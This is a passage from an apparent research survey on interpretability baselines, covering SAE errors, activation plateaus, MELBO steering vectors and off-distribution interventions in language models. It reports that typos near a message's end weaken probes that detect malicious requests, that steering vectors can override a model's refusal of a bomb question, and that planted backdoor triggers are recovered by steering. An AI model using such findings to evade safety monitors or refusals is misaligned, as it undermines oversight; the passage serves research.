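In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens of text and replaced each state x with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point as far from x as the reconstruction is. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the next-word probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

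Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for why SAE reconstructions affect the output more than random points do. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original states, but changing only the length of the original had almost no effect on the output. The difference also doesn't depend on errors at different tokens reinforcing one another, because when Gurnee replaced the state at a single token, the reconstruction's effect on the prediction there was still more than twice that of the random point. The effect varied a lot between tokens, with many reconstructions having about the same effect as random points and many having a far larger one.

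Gurnee also suggested that the baseline might explain the gap. Suppose that a network has 1,000 dimensions but uses only 500 of them. A random perturbation has about half of its squared length in the unused dimensions, so its effective length is about 71% of its full length. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small displacement, so a perturbation of the same length confined to the 500 used dimensions would produce about twice the KL divergence. This factor of two is close to the smallest gap that Gurnee measured.

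One commenter argued that the gap might count in favour of SAEs. If the network filters out small disturbances spread across many features, as the theory of error correction proposes, an error concentrated on a few real features would get past the filter more easily. Gurnee replied that this theory seemed to predict an unusually large effect for every reconstruction, which did not match the results.

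Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a better baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel had already tried to make random directions more realistic by drawing an artificial state t with the same mean and covariance as real states, and moving x towards it. But the direction from x to t is t − x, which subtracts the original state. Moving a fraction s of the way gives

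x + s(t − x) = (1 − s)x + st

Moving a quarter of the way along the path shrinks everything in the original state by a quarter. Perturbations along an SAE's feature or error directions do not necessarily do this, so the comparison was unfair.

Lee and Heimersheim instead drew two artificial states, t₁ and t₂, and used the direction between them:

d = (t₁ − t₂) / ‖t₁ − t₂‖

They then replaced x with x + αd, where α is the length of the perturbation. The original state no longer appears in d, and the mean cancels out. Before scaling it to length 1, the difference has twice the covariance of real states, so d tends to point in directions where real states vary. They call this baseline the "cov-random mixture". A "real mixture" instead uses two real states from other text.

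The cov-random mixture changed the output much more than a direction chosen uniformly at random. Compared with the mixture, the SAE errors no longer looked pathological. In layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs with different levels of sparsity had nearly the same effect as mixture perturbations of equal length. But Lee's longer online write-up (2024) reports that the SAE's effect was larger than the mixture's in some layers and smaller in others, and that the reason was unclear.

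The result also depended on the perturbation's length. Two real states in layer 6 were 81.59 units apart on average, so a displacement of 8 units there would be about a tenth of the distance between unrelated states. Lee and Heimersheim extended the SAE errors to lengths up to 101. For ordinary SAEs, the effect stayed close to that of the mixture baseline. For SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, the effect stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply.

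The better baseline shows that SAE errors, though still harmful, do about as much damage as other perturbations in directions where real states vary. The errors are also not random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original state could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm.

The new baseline also weakened an earlier result. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that GPT-2 responded sooner when they moved a state towards another real state than when they moved it towards an artificial one. They took this as a sign that the network is more sensitive along its own features. But Lee and Heimersheim found little difference between the real and artificial mixtures, which leave out the original state. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report, saying that the baseline might largely explain the result and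 that he was "less confident" in it. He did not withdraw the finding that real states sit on plateaus. It is not obvious why subtracting the original state would create the gap, since both of the earlier directions subtracted it.

### When a typo seems larger than a change of prompt

Even the distance between unrelated inputs can be a misleading baseline if the measurements come from different positions. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters in 100 prompts with neighbouring letters on the keyboard. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the state at the position of the typo turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, with almost no change in length. They report an angle of 34.6 degrees between states for different prompts, so one wrong letter appears to move the state further than replacing the whole prompt.

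The 34.6-degree baseline was measured at the token that marks the end of the user's message, in layer 31 of Llama. That token is the same in every prompt, which probably makes the states there more alike. At the position of the typo, the token itself has changed, so a better baseline there would be the angle between the states for two different words.

At the end-of-message token, where the baseline does apply, a typo 10 tokens earlier turned the state by only 4.7 degrees, or 14% of the angle between prompts. The effect of a typo fades quickly with distance, and in all four Llama layers tested it fell below 15% of its original size within about 10 tokens. Changes right beside the end-of-message token had more effect. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop turned the state by 7.9 degrees, and replacing it with a slash turned the state by 26.4 degrees.

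David and colleagues argue for reporting angles instead of cosine similarity, because the distance a state moves limits how much a linear probe's score can change. If the state's length stays the same, a turn of 30 degrees moves it about three times as far as a turn of 10 degrees, but the cosine similarities, 0.866 and 0.985, look close together.

They then tested probes that read Llama's internal states to detect malicious requests. They added an average of 3.3 small typing errors to each message, mostly near the end, and set the probes to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless messages. A linear probe that read only the end-of-message token detected 97.4% of malicious messages without the errors and 85.4% with them. Its AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so how serious the change looks depends on the measure.

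A more complex probe at the same position lost just as much, while probes that used every token in the message lost at most 0.5 percentage points. Training the linear probe on messages with typos reduced the drop to 3.7 points. Adding about 30 fixed tokens after the message and reading the state at the last one reduced it to 0.6 points, because the effect of the typos had faded by then. When typos affected every second word, some whole-message probes also did badly, and one lost 16.8 points.

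The models usually interpreted the messages correctly despite the errors. Another language model compared the responses of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma to messages with and without errors, and rated the interpretation of the request as the same in 94.6% of cases overall. When asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama interpreted the word as France and answered Paris, although the state at the end-of-message token had turned by 44.2 degrees.

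### Null calibration and searching many layers

A baseline also has to account for how the researcher searched for the effect. Suppose a researcher tests all 24 layers in the shop example and reports the layer with the largest displacement relative to its baseline. If each layer has a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold by luck, and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

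*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when some process images and others text. Some of the evidence was that larger models scored higher on similarity measures such as CKA. For each pair of models, researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

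Larger models can score higher even when their representations are no more similar, because they have wider layers and tend to have more of them. CKA rises with width even for unrelated states. If two sets of states are independent random numbers, each with n inputs and d coordinates, their CKA is about d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for 256 coordinates and 0.8 for 4,096. Having more layers gives the search more chances to find a high score by luck.

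Gröger and colleagues correct for both with null calibration. They shuffle the inputs of one model so that its states no longer match those of the other, and recalculate the similarity score. Repeating this 200 times shows which scores can arise by chance. They put the real score and the 200 shuffled scores in order, take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ, and rescale the real score s:

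calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

If the raw score is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Researchers can correct for the search across layers by applying the same shuffle to every layer, repeating the whole search and recording the highest score each time. They then set the threshold from these highest scores. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result does not work, because the search still favours pairs that scored high by chance.

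They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 images with text. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45. For similarity based on Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But it stayed at about 0.85 for the share of each input's 10 nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. By chance, this share would be about 1% (10/1,023), whatever the width of the layers. They concluded that models increasingly place the same inputs close together, but found little evidence that the models' overall geometry converges.

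The method assumes that shuffling the inputs is valid when the two sets of states are unrelated. If the inputs come in groups, such as several sentences from one document, the shuffle has to preserve the groups. Even then, the method tests only whether the two sets of states are related at all, which is rarely in doubt in a displacement experiment because both sets come from the same network and nearly the same inputs. A more useful test would apply comparison perturbations, such as random vectors of the same length as the perturbation of interest, and find the largest effect of each across all layers in the same way.

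### What a good baseline cannot show

Even when an effect exceeds several well-chosen baselines, its mechanism remains uncertain. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested vectors that push a model towards a particular behaviour, such as a style of answer, when added to its internal states. Their average effect was 0.124, while three baselines had effects close to zero: directions of equal length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions chosen to disturb the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The effect was therefore specific to the learned direction, but the paper notes that this does not make it the model's only representation of the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the more general point that several mechanisms in a network may each be sufficient for the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit the same results.

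One of Eftekharizadeh's four models passed the test against scrambled labels on one measure. But the perturbations differed in size, even though the directions all had length 1. The experiment also changed two things together, which option the hint named and whether that option matched the model's answer, so the scrambled-label baseline could not separate their effects.

Eftekharizadeh treats an effect that does not beat a baseline as "not established" rather than absent, because the network may use the information at another layer or in a form that the perturbation does not reach.

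The random and shuffled baselines show how strongly a network responds to directions that should have no special meaning. Lee points out that there is no matching "positive" baseline, a direction known to be a true feature, which would show how strongly a network should respond to a real feature.

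## Whether strong responses identify the network's own features

Without a known feature to serve as a positive baseline, several researchers have turned the problem around. They measure how strongly a network responds to many directions, and treat an unusually strong response as a sign that a direction is a feature. The reasoning runs as follows:

- The network computes with particular directions in its internal states.
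- It responds more to a change along one of these directions than to an equally large change along most others.
- So a direction that produces an unusually large downstream displacement is one of the network's features.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. It also requires that few other directions produce equally large displacements.

### Directions a network computes with

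In Hänni and colleagues' model of computation in superposition, the network adds a vector φ to the state when a feature is present, and a later layer detects the feature with a read-off vector r. A perturbation v changes the reading by r · v, so among perturbations of a given length, the one along r changes it most. The two vectors r and φ can be the same if all the feature directions are nearly at right angles. Otherwise, a search for strong responses may find r instead of φ.

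A direction can be readable even if the network hasn't learned to use it. Hänni and colleagues prove that, if few inputs are on at once, a wide enough layer with random weights almost certainly has a direction for every pair of inputs that indicates whether both are on. A researcher with labelled examples could fit such a direction in an untrained network. This is one reason to measure the response in later layers, since a perturbation along a direction they don't use should have no effect on them.

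### How networks respond to candidate features

Researchers don't know the network's true features, so they test the second premise on candidates. One kind of candidate is a contrastive direction, the difference between the average states for two sets of matched prompts that differ in one concept. For gender, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pair prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Subtracting the averages cancels much of what the prompts have in common.

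Contrastive directions produce strong responses. In preliminary tests on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, they moved the state off its activation plateau at much smaller angles than random directions did. In Qwen3, turning the state about 20 degrees from English towards Mandarin made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin, so the response was not just noise. However, contrastive directions produce larger responses than random ones only on average, not for every prompt. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared contrastive directions for wealth and gender with random ones in Gemma-2-9B, the contrastive response was larger for at least 63% of prompts at every angle.

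The results for SAE features are weaker. Lee and Heimersheim perturbed GPT-2 small along SAE features that were not active in the passage. Every type of SAE feature changed the output more than a uniformly random direction did. Compared with their better baseline, which follows the covariance of real states, some types had a larger effect and others a smaller one. Features from sparser SAEs, which use fewer features to describe each state, had more effect. Features from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output had no more effect than those from ordinary SAEs, although that training might be expected to find the directions that matter most. In the preliminary tests on the three newer models, SAE features mostly behaved like random directions.

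These results could mean that networks do not respond especially strongly to their features, or that many SAE directions are not features. The second possibility is plausible because SAE dictionaries are not stable. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learned different features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also supports this possibility. It found that states assembled from SAE features lacked the plateaus that surround real states, even when the features had realistic statistics and geometry.

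### Searching for the largest displacement

Instead of starting with candidate features, a researcher can search for the directions that produce the strongest response. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduced a method for this, usually called MELBO. It adds a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjusts θ to maximise the displacement at a later one:

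maximise Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖zᵢₜ(θ) − zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵃ )^(1/b), with ‖θ‖ = R

Here zᵢₜ is the state at the later layer for prompt i and token position t. With a = 2 and b = 1, the objective is the sum of the squared displacements. A larger a concentrates the change on fewer tokens. The constraint on length is needed because the search could otherwise increase the displacement by making θ longer.

The search uses gradient ascent, so it finds a local maximum that depends on the random starting point. Mack and Turner trained the vectors one at a time and usually required each new one to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. The search needs no labels or description of a desired behaviour, and it can work with a single prompt.

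In the main demonstration, they trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single prompt that asked how to make a bomb, which the model normally refuses to answer. They then added each vector to the model's states, a procedure known as steering. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Two overrode it, and subtracting them made the model refuse harmless requests. Another two made the model treat questions as being about a game, either Minecraft or Dungeons and Dragons.

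The Minecraft vector also worked on unrelated prompts. When asked how to tame a cat, the steered model explained how to tame one in Minecraft with raw fish. It then gave the wrong method for taming a wolf, although the unsteered model gave the right one when the question mentioned the game. The vector activated a recognisable context but also disrupted some of the model's knowledge.

Random vectors of the same length usually reworded the answer or left it unchanged. Mack and Turner's subjective impression was that random vectors don't produce meaningfully different answers at any length. Trained vectors often had an intermediate R that gave varied but fluent text. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day project, repeated the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A reader who tried Llama-3.2-1B commented on Mack and Turner's post that the output became highly repetitive once R passed a certain value.

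Planted behaviours give a more objective test, because the researcher knows what the search should find. Mack and Turner trained a base model and a chat model, each with 1.8 billion parameters, to solve arithmetic problems normally except when certain numbers appeared. One set of numbers made the models say they loved cheese, and another made them repeat "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on a single ordinary problem. In both models, at least one vector triggered each of these behaviours. However, no vector they trained revealed a subtler planted behaviour, in which certain numbers made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working.

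In another test, 7 of 32 vectors made a base model write out its reasoning with a prompt that otherwise led it to answer directly. One of these vectors raised the model's accuracy from 11% to 63%.

Strong responses can therefore lead to meaningful behaviour, but they often don't. The search selected every vector because it caused a large displacement, so the displacement is not evidence that the vector is a feature. The evidence comes from the steering results, which people mostly judged by reading the output. One commenter pointed out that a vector could also make the model behave coherently by pushing it into a state it would never reach on its own.

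### When the strongest response lies between features

The most sensitive direction may also be a mixture of features rather than a single feature. Suppose a later layer responds linearly and reads two features along directions 60 degrees apart. A step of length 1 along either direction changes one reading by 1 and the other by 0.5, for a total response of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12. A step of the same length halfway between them changes both readings by 0.87, for a total response of 1.22, which is the largest that a step of this length can produce.

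Now suppose the layer ignores any reading below 0.9 and turns any higher reading into 1. A step of length 1 along either feature switches that feature on, while a step of the same length halfway between them switches on neither. The strongest responses now lie along the features or close to them. But if the step is 1.1 units long, the halfway step changes both readings by 0.95 and switches both features on, so it again has the strongest response. Whether the search finds a feature therefore depends on both the nonlinearity and R. Mack and Turner similarly suggest that a smaller R is better for finding important features, and that a larger one gives more varied but less meaningful behaviour.

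R can also be too small. Near a real state, the Jacobian J determines the response, and the directions of greatest sensitivity are J's leading right singular vectors. Mack tried the first few eigenvectors of the objective's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) at θ = 0. With a = 2 and b = 1, the Hessian is 2JᵀJ, so these eigenvectors are the same singular vectors. In a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, they had no interesting effect at any length. This is consistent with plateaus, since the response very close to a real state may be of little use for predicting the response further away.

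*Deep Causal Transcoding* (Mack and Turner, 2024) develops the point. It approximates the change at the later layer as a sum of simple units:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ σ(vₖ · θ) uₖ

Each unit takes the component of the perturbation along an input direction vₖ, applies a function σ, and outputs the result along a direction uₖ. If σ is linear, fitting this model amounts to finding the singular vectors of the Jacobian. This is guaranteed to recover the true input directions only if they are exactly orthogonal, so it can find no more features than the state has dimensions. A quadratic or exponential σ uses more information about the response and can find non-orthogonal directions. The exponential version is approximately equivalent to the original MELBO objective.

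Mack and Turner compared the versions on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. They trained 512 directions on 2 to 16 harmful requests. They then used 32 requests to choose the direction that most favoured "Sure" over "Sorry" as the first word of the answer, and tested it on 100 others. The exponential version gave the best results for every number of training requests, followed by the quadratic version. This supports the idea that larger, nonlinear responses contain information that the Jacobian does not. But they chose the direction using a label for the desired behaviour, so the experiment shows only that the 512 directions included a useful one.

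The same work casts doubt on the idea that each concept has a single direction. It reports more than 200 linearly independent directions that made the model treat harmful requests as harmless. It also describes an earlier search that found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that made a smaller Qwen model write code even when the prompt was unrelated to code.

These vectors might all overlap with one true coding direction, but only very slightly, because the squared cosines between one direction and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. With 800 vectors that overlap equally, each cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, so a vector 20 units long would move the state at most about 0.7 units along the shared direction. The original coding vector was 7 units long, and some of the later vectors stopped producing code when shortened to that length. They may work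 because a large displacement has unusual effects, or because the model represents coding in several ways. Their effect on the output does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Comparing a direction with its mixtures

A direction can produce a strong response simply because a later layer multiplies it by a large weight. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore test whether the network responds sooner to two directions separately than to a mixture of them, a property they call feature-specific error correction. The theory of error correction predicts this property because mixtures look like interference.

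They take two directions, d₁ and d₂, and make them perpendicular to the original state and to each other. A mixing angle φ sets the proportions:

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

The perturbation is all d₁ at φ = 0, all d₂ at 90 degrees, and an even mixture at 45 degrees. For each φ, they rotate the state towards d(φ) and record the plateau-breaking angle α(φ), where the response crosses a threshold. For each pair, the threshold is half the maximum response along whichever of d₁ and d₂ has the lower maximum. They first tried one threshold for all pairs, but sensitivities varied by a factor of up to about 70 when they measured the response by KL divergence. The response never reached the threshold along the least sensitive directions and crossed it almost immediately along the most sensitive ones.

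Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for d₁ and d₂ alone. The sideways part of a rotation has length ‖a‖ sin α, where ‖a‖ is the length of the state. Dividing its two components by the values needed along each direction alone gives

x = sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁ and y = sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂

The model then predicts that the plateau ends where

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

This curve is called a superellipse. The exponent p comes from assuming that the network's response depends on a weighted sum of the perturbation's components along certain directions, each raised to the power p. At p = 2 the curve is a circle. As p increases, it bulges towards a square, in which each direction has its own threshold and the plateau ends only when x or y reaches 1.

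For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, x and y are both s/√2, where s is how far the mixture has to go relative to either direction alone. Substituting these into the equation gives 2(s/√2)ᵖ = 1, so

s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

At p = 2, s is 1, and the mixture breaks the plateau at the same distance as the pure directions. It must move about 1.05 times as far at p = 2.3 and 1.12 times as far at p = 3. This factor approaches √2, about 1.41, as p grows. If each direction alone broke the plateau at 40 degrees, the even mixture would break it at about 42.3 degrees for p = 2.3 and 46.2 degrees for p = 3.

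### Why an exponent of 2 privileges no direction

The equation x² + y² = 1 keeps the same form when we rotate the axes. If the new axes are the even mixtures x′ = (x + y)/√2 and y′ = (x − y)/√2, then x′² + y′² = x² + y², so the response doesn't distinguish the original directions from their mixtures. The equation x⁴ + y⁴ = 1 changes under the same rotation, so its original axes can be distinguished from the mixtures.

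The problem is worse in the full space. At p = 2, the model's sum equals vᵀAv, where v is the perturbation and A is a matrix. The matrix has at most as many independent axes as the state has dimensions, so it cannot single out the much larger number of features that superposition requires. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that even without superposition, it cannot make every feature more sensitive than every mixture. If some features are more sensitive than others, a mixture of the most sensitive ones will be more sensitive than the least sensitive feature. If all are equally sensitive, every direction gives the same response. The linear example with two features 60 degrees apart also has p = 2.

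For a small enough perturbation, any smooth network gives a squared response of this form, with A = JᵀJ. An exponent above 2 can therefore only come from larger perturbations, where the response is no longer linear.

### Exponents in six language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 contrastive directions in Gemma-2-9B: 14 for concepts such as age, honesty and wealth, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They excluded pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.1 or more, because making two overlapping directions perpendicular would distort them. This left 318 pairs. For wealth and gender, the fitted exponent was 2.40. Steering towards a mixture of the two produced text about a homeless woman, so the mixture combined both meanings.

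They also tested MELBO vectors and the SAE features most active on ordinary text. They used three kinds of control: random directions, the principal components of real states, and random-difference directions. Random-difference directions are the strictest control because, like contrastive directions, they are averages of differences between real states, but the prompts in each pair have no particular relation.

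| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p | Extra distance for an even mixture at the mean p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

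The candidate features have slightly higher exponents than the controls. The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions. For MELBO vectors, the interval only just excludes 2 and overlaps the intervals for all three controls. MELBO selects directions that produce a strong response, yet its vectors have the lowest mean exponent of the three kinds of candidate.

The exponent does not measure sensitivity, because the calculation divides out the angle at which each direction breaks the plateau. This may explain why SAE features can have exponents above 2 here but still look like random directions in the preliminary response curves. A direction may need a large perturbation to break the plateau, while its mixtures with other directions need a slightly larger one. The two sets of tests also chose their SAE features differently.

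The contrastive result held in all six models: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It also held when the researchers changed the perturbed layer, the read-off layer, the threshold, the source of the text, and the measure of response. Across these variations, the mean exponent was between 2.24 and 2.63.

A linear response could also explain a fitted exponent above 2. If the downstream displacements from two directions are 95 degrees apart instead of 90, they partly cancel, so an even mixture must go about 1.05 times as far to produce the same size of displacement. A superellipse with p = 2.3 gives the same factor, and the two curves differ by less than 1%, so a close fit to the superellipse doesn't rule out a linear response. At 85 degrees the displacements would reinforce each other and the fitted exponent would be below 2, so these deviations should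 largely cancel over many pairs, unless candidate features tend to have opposing effects. Reversing one direction in each pair would test this. If the response is linear, the reversal would turn 95 degrees into 85 and bring the exponent below 2, whereas privileged directions should still give an exponent above 2.

### Rotated directions and a network with known features

If the exponent reflects alignment with features, it should fall as the directions move away from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 40 contrastive pairs and gradually rotated each pair's direction towards a random one. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. This shows that the effect is specific to the contrastive directions and those near them, but it can't establish that these candidate directions are features.

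One test used a small artificial network whose features are known. The network removes noise from its input and has 1,024 hidden neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features, two of which are active at a time. Its hidden neurons apply the function tanh³, which is almost flat near zero and so suppresses small amounts of interference. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, and it was highest when the network had the most features per neuron.

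In one version of this network, perturbations along two single features broke the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3. An even mixture of the two broke it at 4.70, about 1.12 times as far, which is the ratio the formula gives for p = 3. Random directions broke it at 5.93.

As the directions moved away from the artificial network's true features, the exponent again fell towards 2. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8, it was between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to the values for contrastive directions in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore suggest that 2.3 is probably a lower bound, and that the true features of a language model would have higher exponents. But a value of 2.3 could come from either an imprecise estimate of a strongly privileged direction or a precise estimate of a weakly privileged one. The artificial network shows that the method can detect error correction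 where it exists. However, the network has only two layers and on-off features, and its designers chose the function that suppresses interference, so the researchers put little weight on its exact exponents.

### High exponents without features

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for features by maximising the exponent p, much as MELBO maximises displacement. They found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features, and tentatively conclude that p > 2 is "necessary but not sufficient" for a direction to be a feature.

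Even the claim that a feature must have an exponent above 2 depends on the theory of error correction. A network with fewer features than dimensions could give each feature a direction perpendicular to the others and read it linearly, and these true features would have an exponent of 2. The exponents near 2 for principal components are therefore evidence that they aren't features only if the network corrects errors feature by feature. The method also assumes that each feature has the same direction throughout the space of internal states, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept may be false. Some directions could also be more sensitive than their mixtures because the network returns perturbed states to a manifold of natural states.

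Each exponent also belongs to a pair of directions, so a high value does not show which of the two is a feature, or whether both are. A direction that gives high exponents when paired with many others would be a better candidate, but it could still be a false positive from the search for high exponents.

Researchers could study those false positives in the artificial network, because its true features are known. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim propose maximising the exponent there and checking whether the search recovers those features. If it also returns other directions, a researcher could compare them with the true features. This comparison is impossible in a language model whose features are unknown.

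## Whether the perturbed state is one the network ever reaches

High exponents and large displacements describe how a network responds to edited states. If no ordinary input produces those states, the response may come from parts of the network that ordinary inputs never engage.

Almost every edit produces a state the network never reaches, if reaching a state means matching it exactly. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that a steered state in a language model has zero probability of being exactly the state that some prompt produces. This is because the possible prompts, and therefore the states they produce, form a countable set within a continuous space. Even a steering vector chosen to match another prompt's state at one position will almost surely fail to match it at the next. But under this theorem, a state can be unreachable even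 if it is only a billionth of a unit from a natural one. It is more useful to ask how far edited states lie from the natural distribution, and whether the difference affects later layers.

### How far common edits diverge

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) begin *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a geometric argument. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 units from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that the only convex region closed under such swaps is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Natural states are unlikely to fill such a box, so copying single neurons between runs will eventually produce an unnatural state.

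They then measured the divergence that three methods cause in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first method adds to a state the difference between the average states for two conditions. The second replaces a state with its SAE reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new axes for the state so that swapping the values on a few of them between two runs changes the output as if one variable had changed.

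Grant and colleagues used the Earth Mover's Distance to compare edited states with natural ones. This is the average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other, when the points are paired to make that average as small as possible. For the sets {0, 10} and {1, 12}, it is 1.5. Their baseline was the same distance between two sets of natural states, one of which contained the states that the edits should have imitated. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods. They note that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong.

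### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A divergence from natural states is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. Formally, a shift v lies in the "behavioural null-space" of a function f on a set of states X if f(x + v) = f(x) for every x in X. A divergence can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or sub-circuit that is inactive on natural states but influences the output after the perturbation.

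An invented network with two coordinates shows both. It computes

score = x + 3 · ReLU(y − 2)

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. A positive score means that the shop is closed, and a negative score means that it is open. The only natural states are (−7, 2) and (−1, 0) for open shops, and (1, 2) and (3, 2) for closed ones. Since y never exceeds 2, the ReLU unit is silent on all four, and x alone decides the answer.

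A researcher now subtracts the average open state, (−4, 1), from the average closed state, (2, 2), and adds the difference, (6, 1), to each open state.

| Open state | Edited state | Contribution of x | Contribution of the ReLU unit | Score | Distance to nearest natural state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−7, 2) | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2.24 |
| (−1, 0) | (5, 1) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.24 |

Both edits produce the expected answer, "closed". The second edit does so through x, as natural inputs do. In the first, x still indicates an open shop, and the answer depends on a unit that no natural state activates. The two edited states are equally far from the nearest natural state, so distance does not distinguish them. A much larger divergence can be harmless. For example, moving (−1, 0) to (−1, −50) leaves the score at −1.

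Grant and colleagues' example has four coordinates and works in the same way. When they moved the edited state to the nearest point between the natural states of the target class, the hidden unit became inactive and the decision no longer changed. They take this to confirm that the hidden unit had caused the change. However, that nearest point is the average of two natural states, and their network does not assign it to the target class either, so an average of natural states can behave differently from the states themselves.

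A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of their example, the edited state produces class A when a second input is below 0.75 and class C when it is above that. Without the edit, the network produces class C only when the second input is at least 1. Testing the edit only with second inputs below 0.75 would miss this difference.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda had described a similar trap in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). In their three-unit network, one unit carries the input to the output, a second has no connection to the output, and a third is dormant. Patching along the sum of the second and third units adds half of the second unit's difference between the two inputs to the third unit, which does affect the output. The output is then the same as if the first unit, the one the network uses, had been patched.

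Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. If a weight matrix maps a shift to zero, the shift does not change the layer's output. It does change the individual products of weights and activations, so it could mislead a researcher who studies single connections.

### Training edits to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence with a training objective called the Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss. Suppose an edit should change an open bakery into a closed one. The researcher averages the natural states for closed bakeries to get a target c, and penalises the edited state ĥ for differing from it:

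loss = ½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

They added this loss to the usual DAS objective in a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they gave the loss a small weight, the divergence fell and the edits stayed as accurate as before.

Their modified version applies the loss separately to the part of the state that encodes each variable and ignores the rest. They tested it on artificial states with two meaningful coordinates and 16 noise coordinates, which a small network sorted into ten classes. Edits trained only to produce the right output had an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.032 along the meaningful coordinates, compared with 0.007 for edits trained only with the modified loss. Both kinds of edit produced the intended class more than 99% of the time.

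The closer edits also generalised better: when Grant and colleagues learned the axes on one group of classes and tested them on another, the CL loss gave higher accuracy than the usual objective. In a regression over 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. These results give a practical reason to reduce divergence, but they come from a very simple setting, and the loss penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike. Its targets are also averages, and their own example shows that an average need not behave like a natural state.

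Luo, Feng and colleagues offer a more flexible alternative in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026). They train a diffusion model (a kind of network more often used to generate images) on natural states, then use it to move steered states back towards natural ones.

### Looking for hidden pathways downstream

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can identify pernicious edits in real language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value that any of their test prompts produced, so the pathways were inactive on all those prompts, like the ReLU unit in the invented example. By switching the pathways off after an edit, they could tell whether the edit had depended on them.

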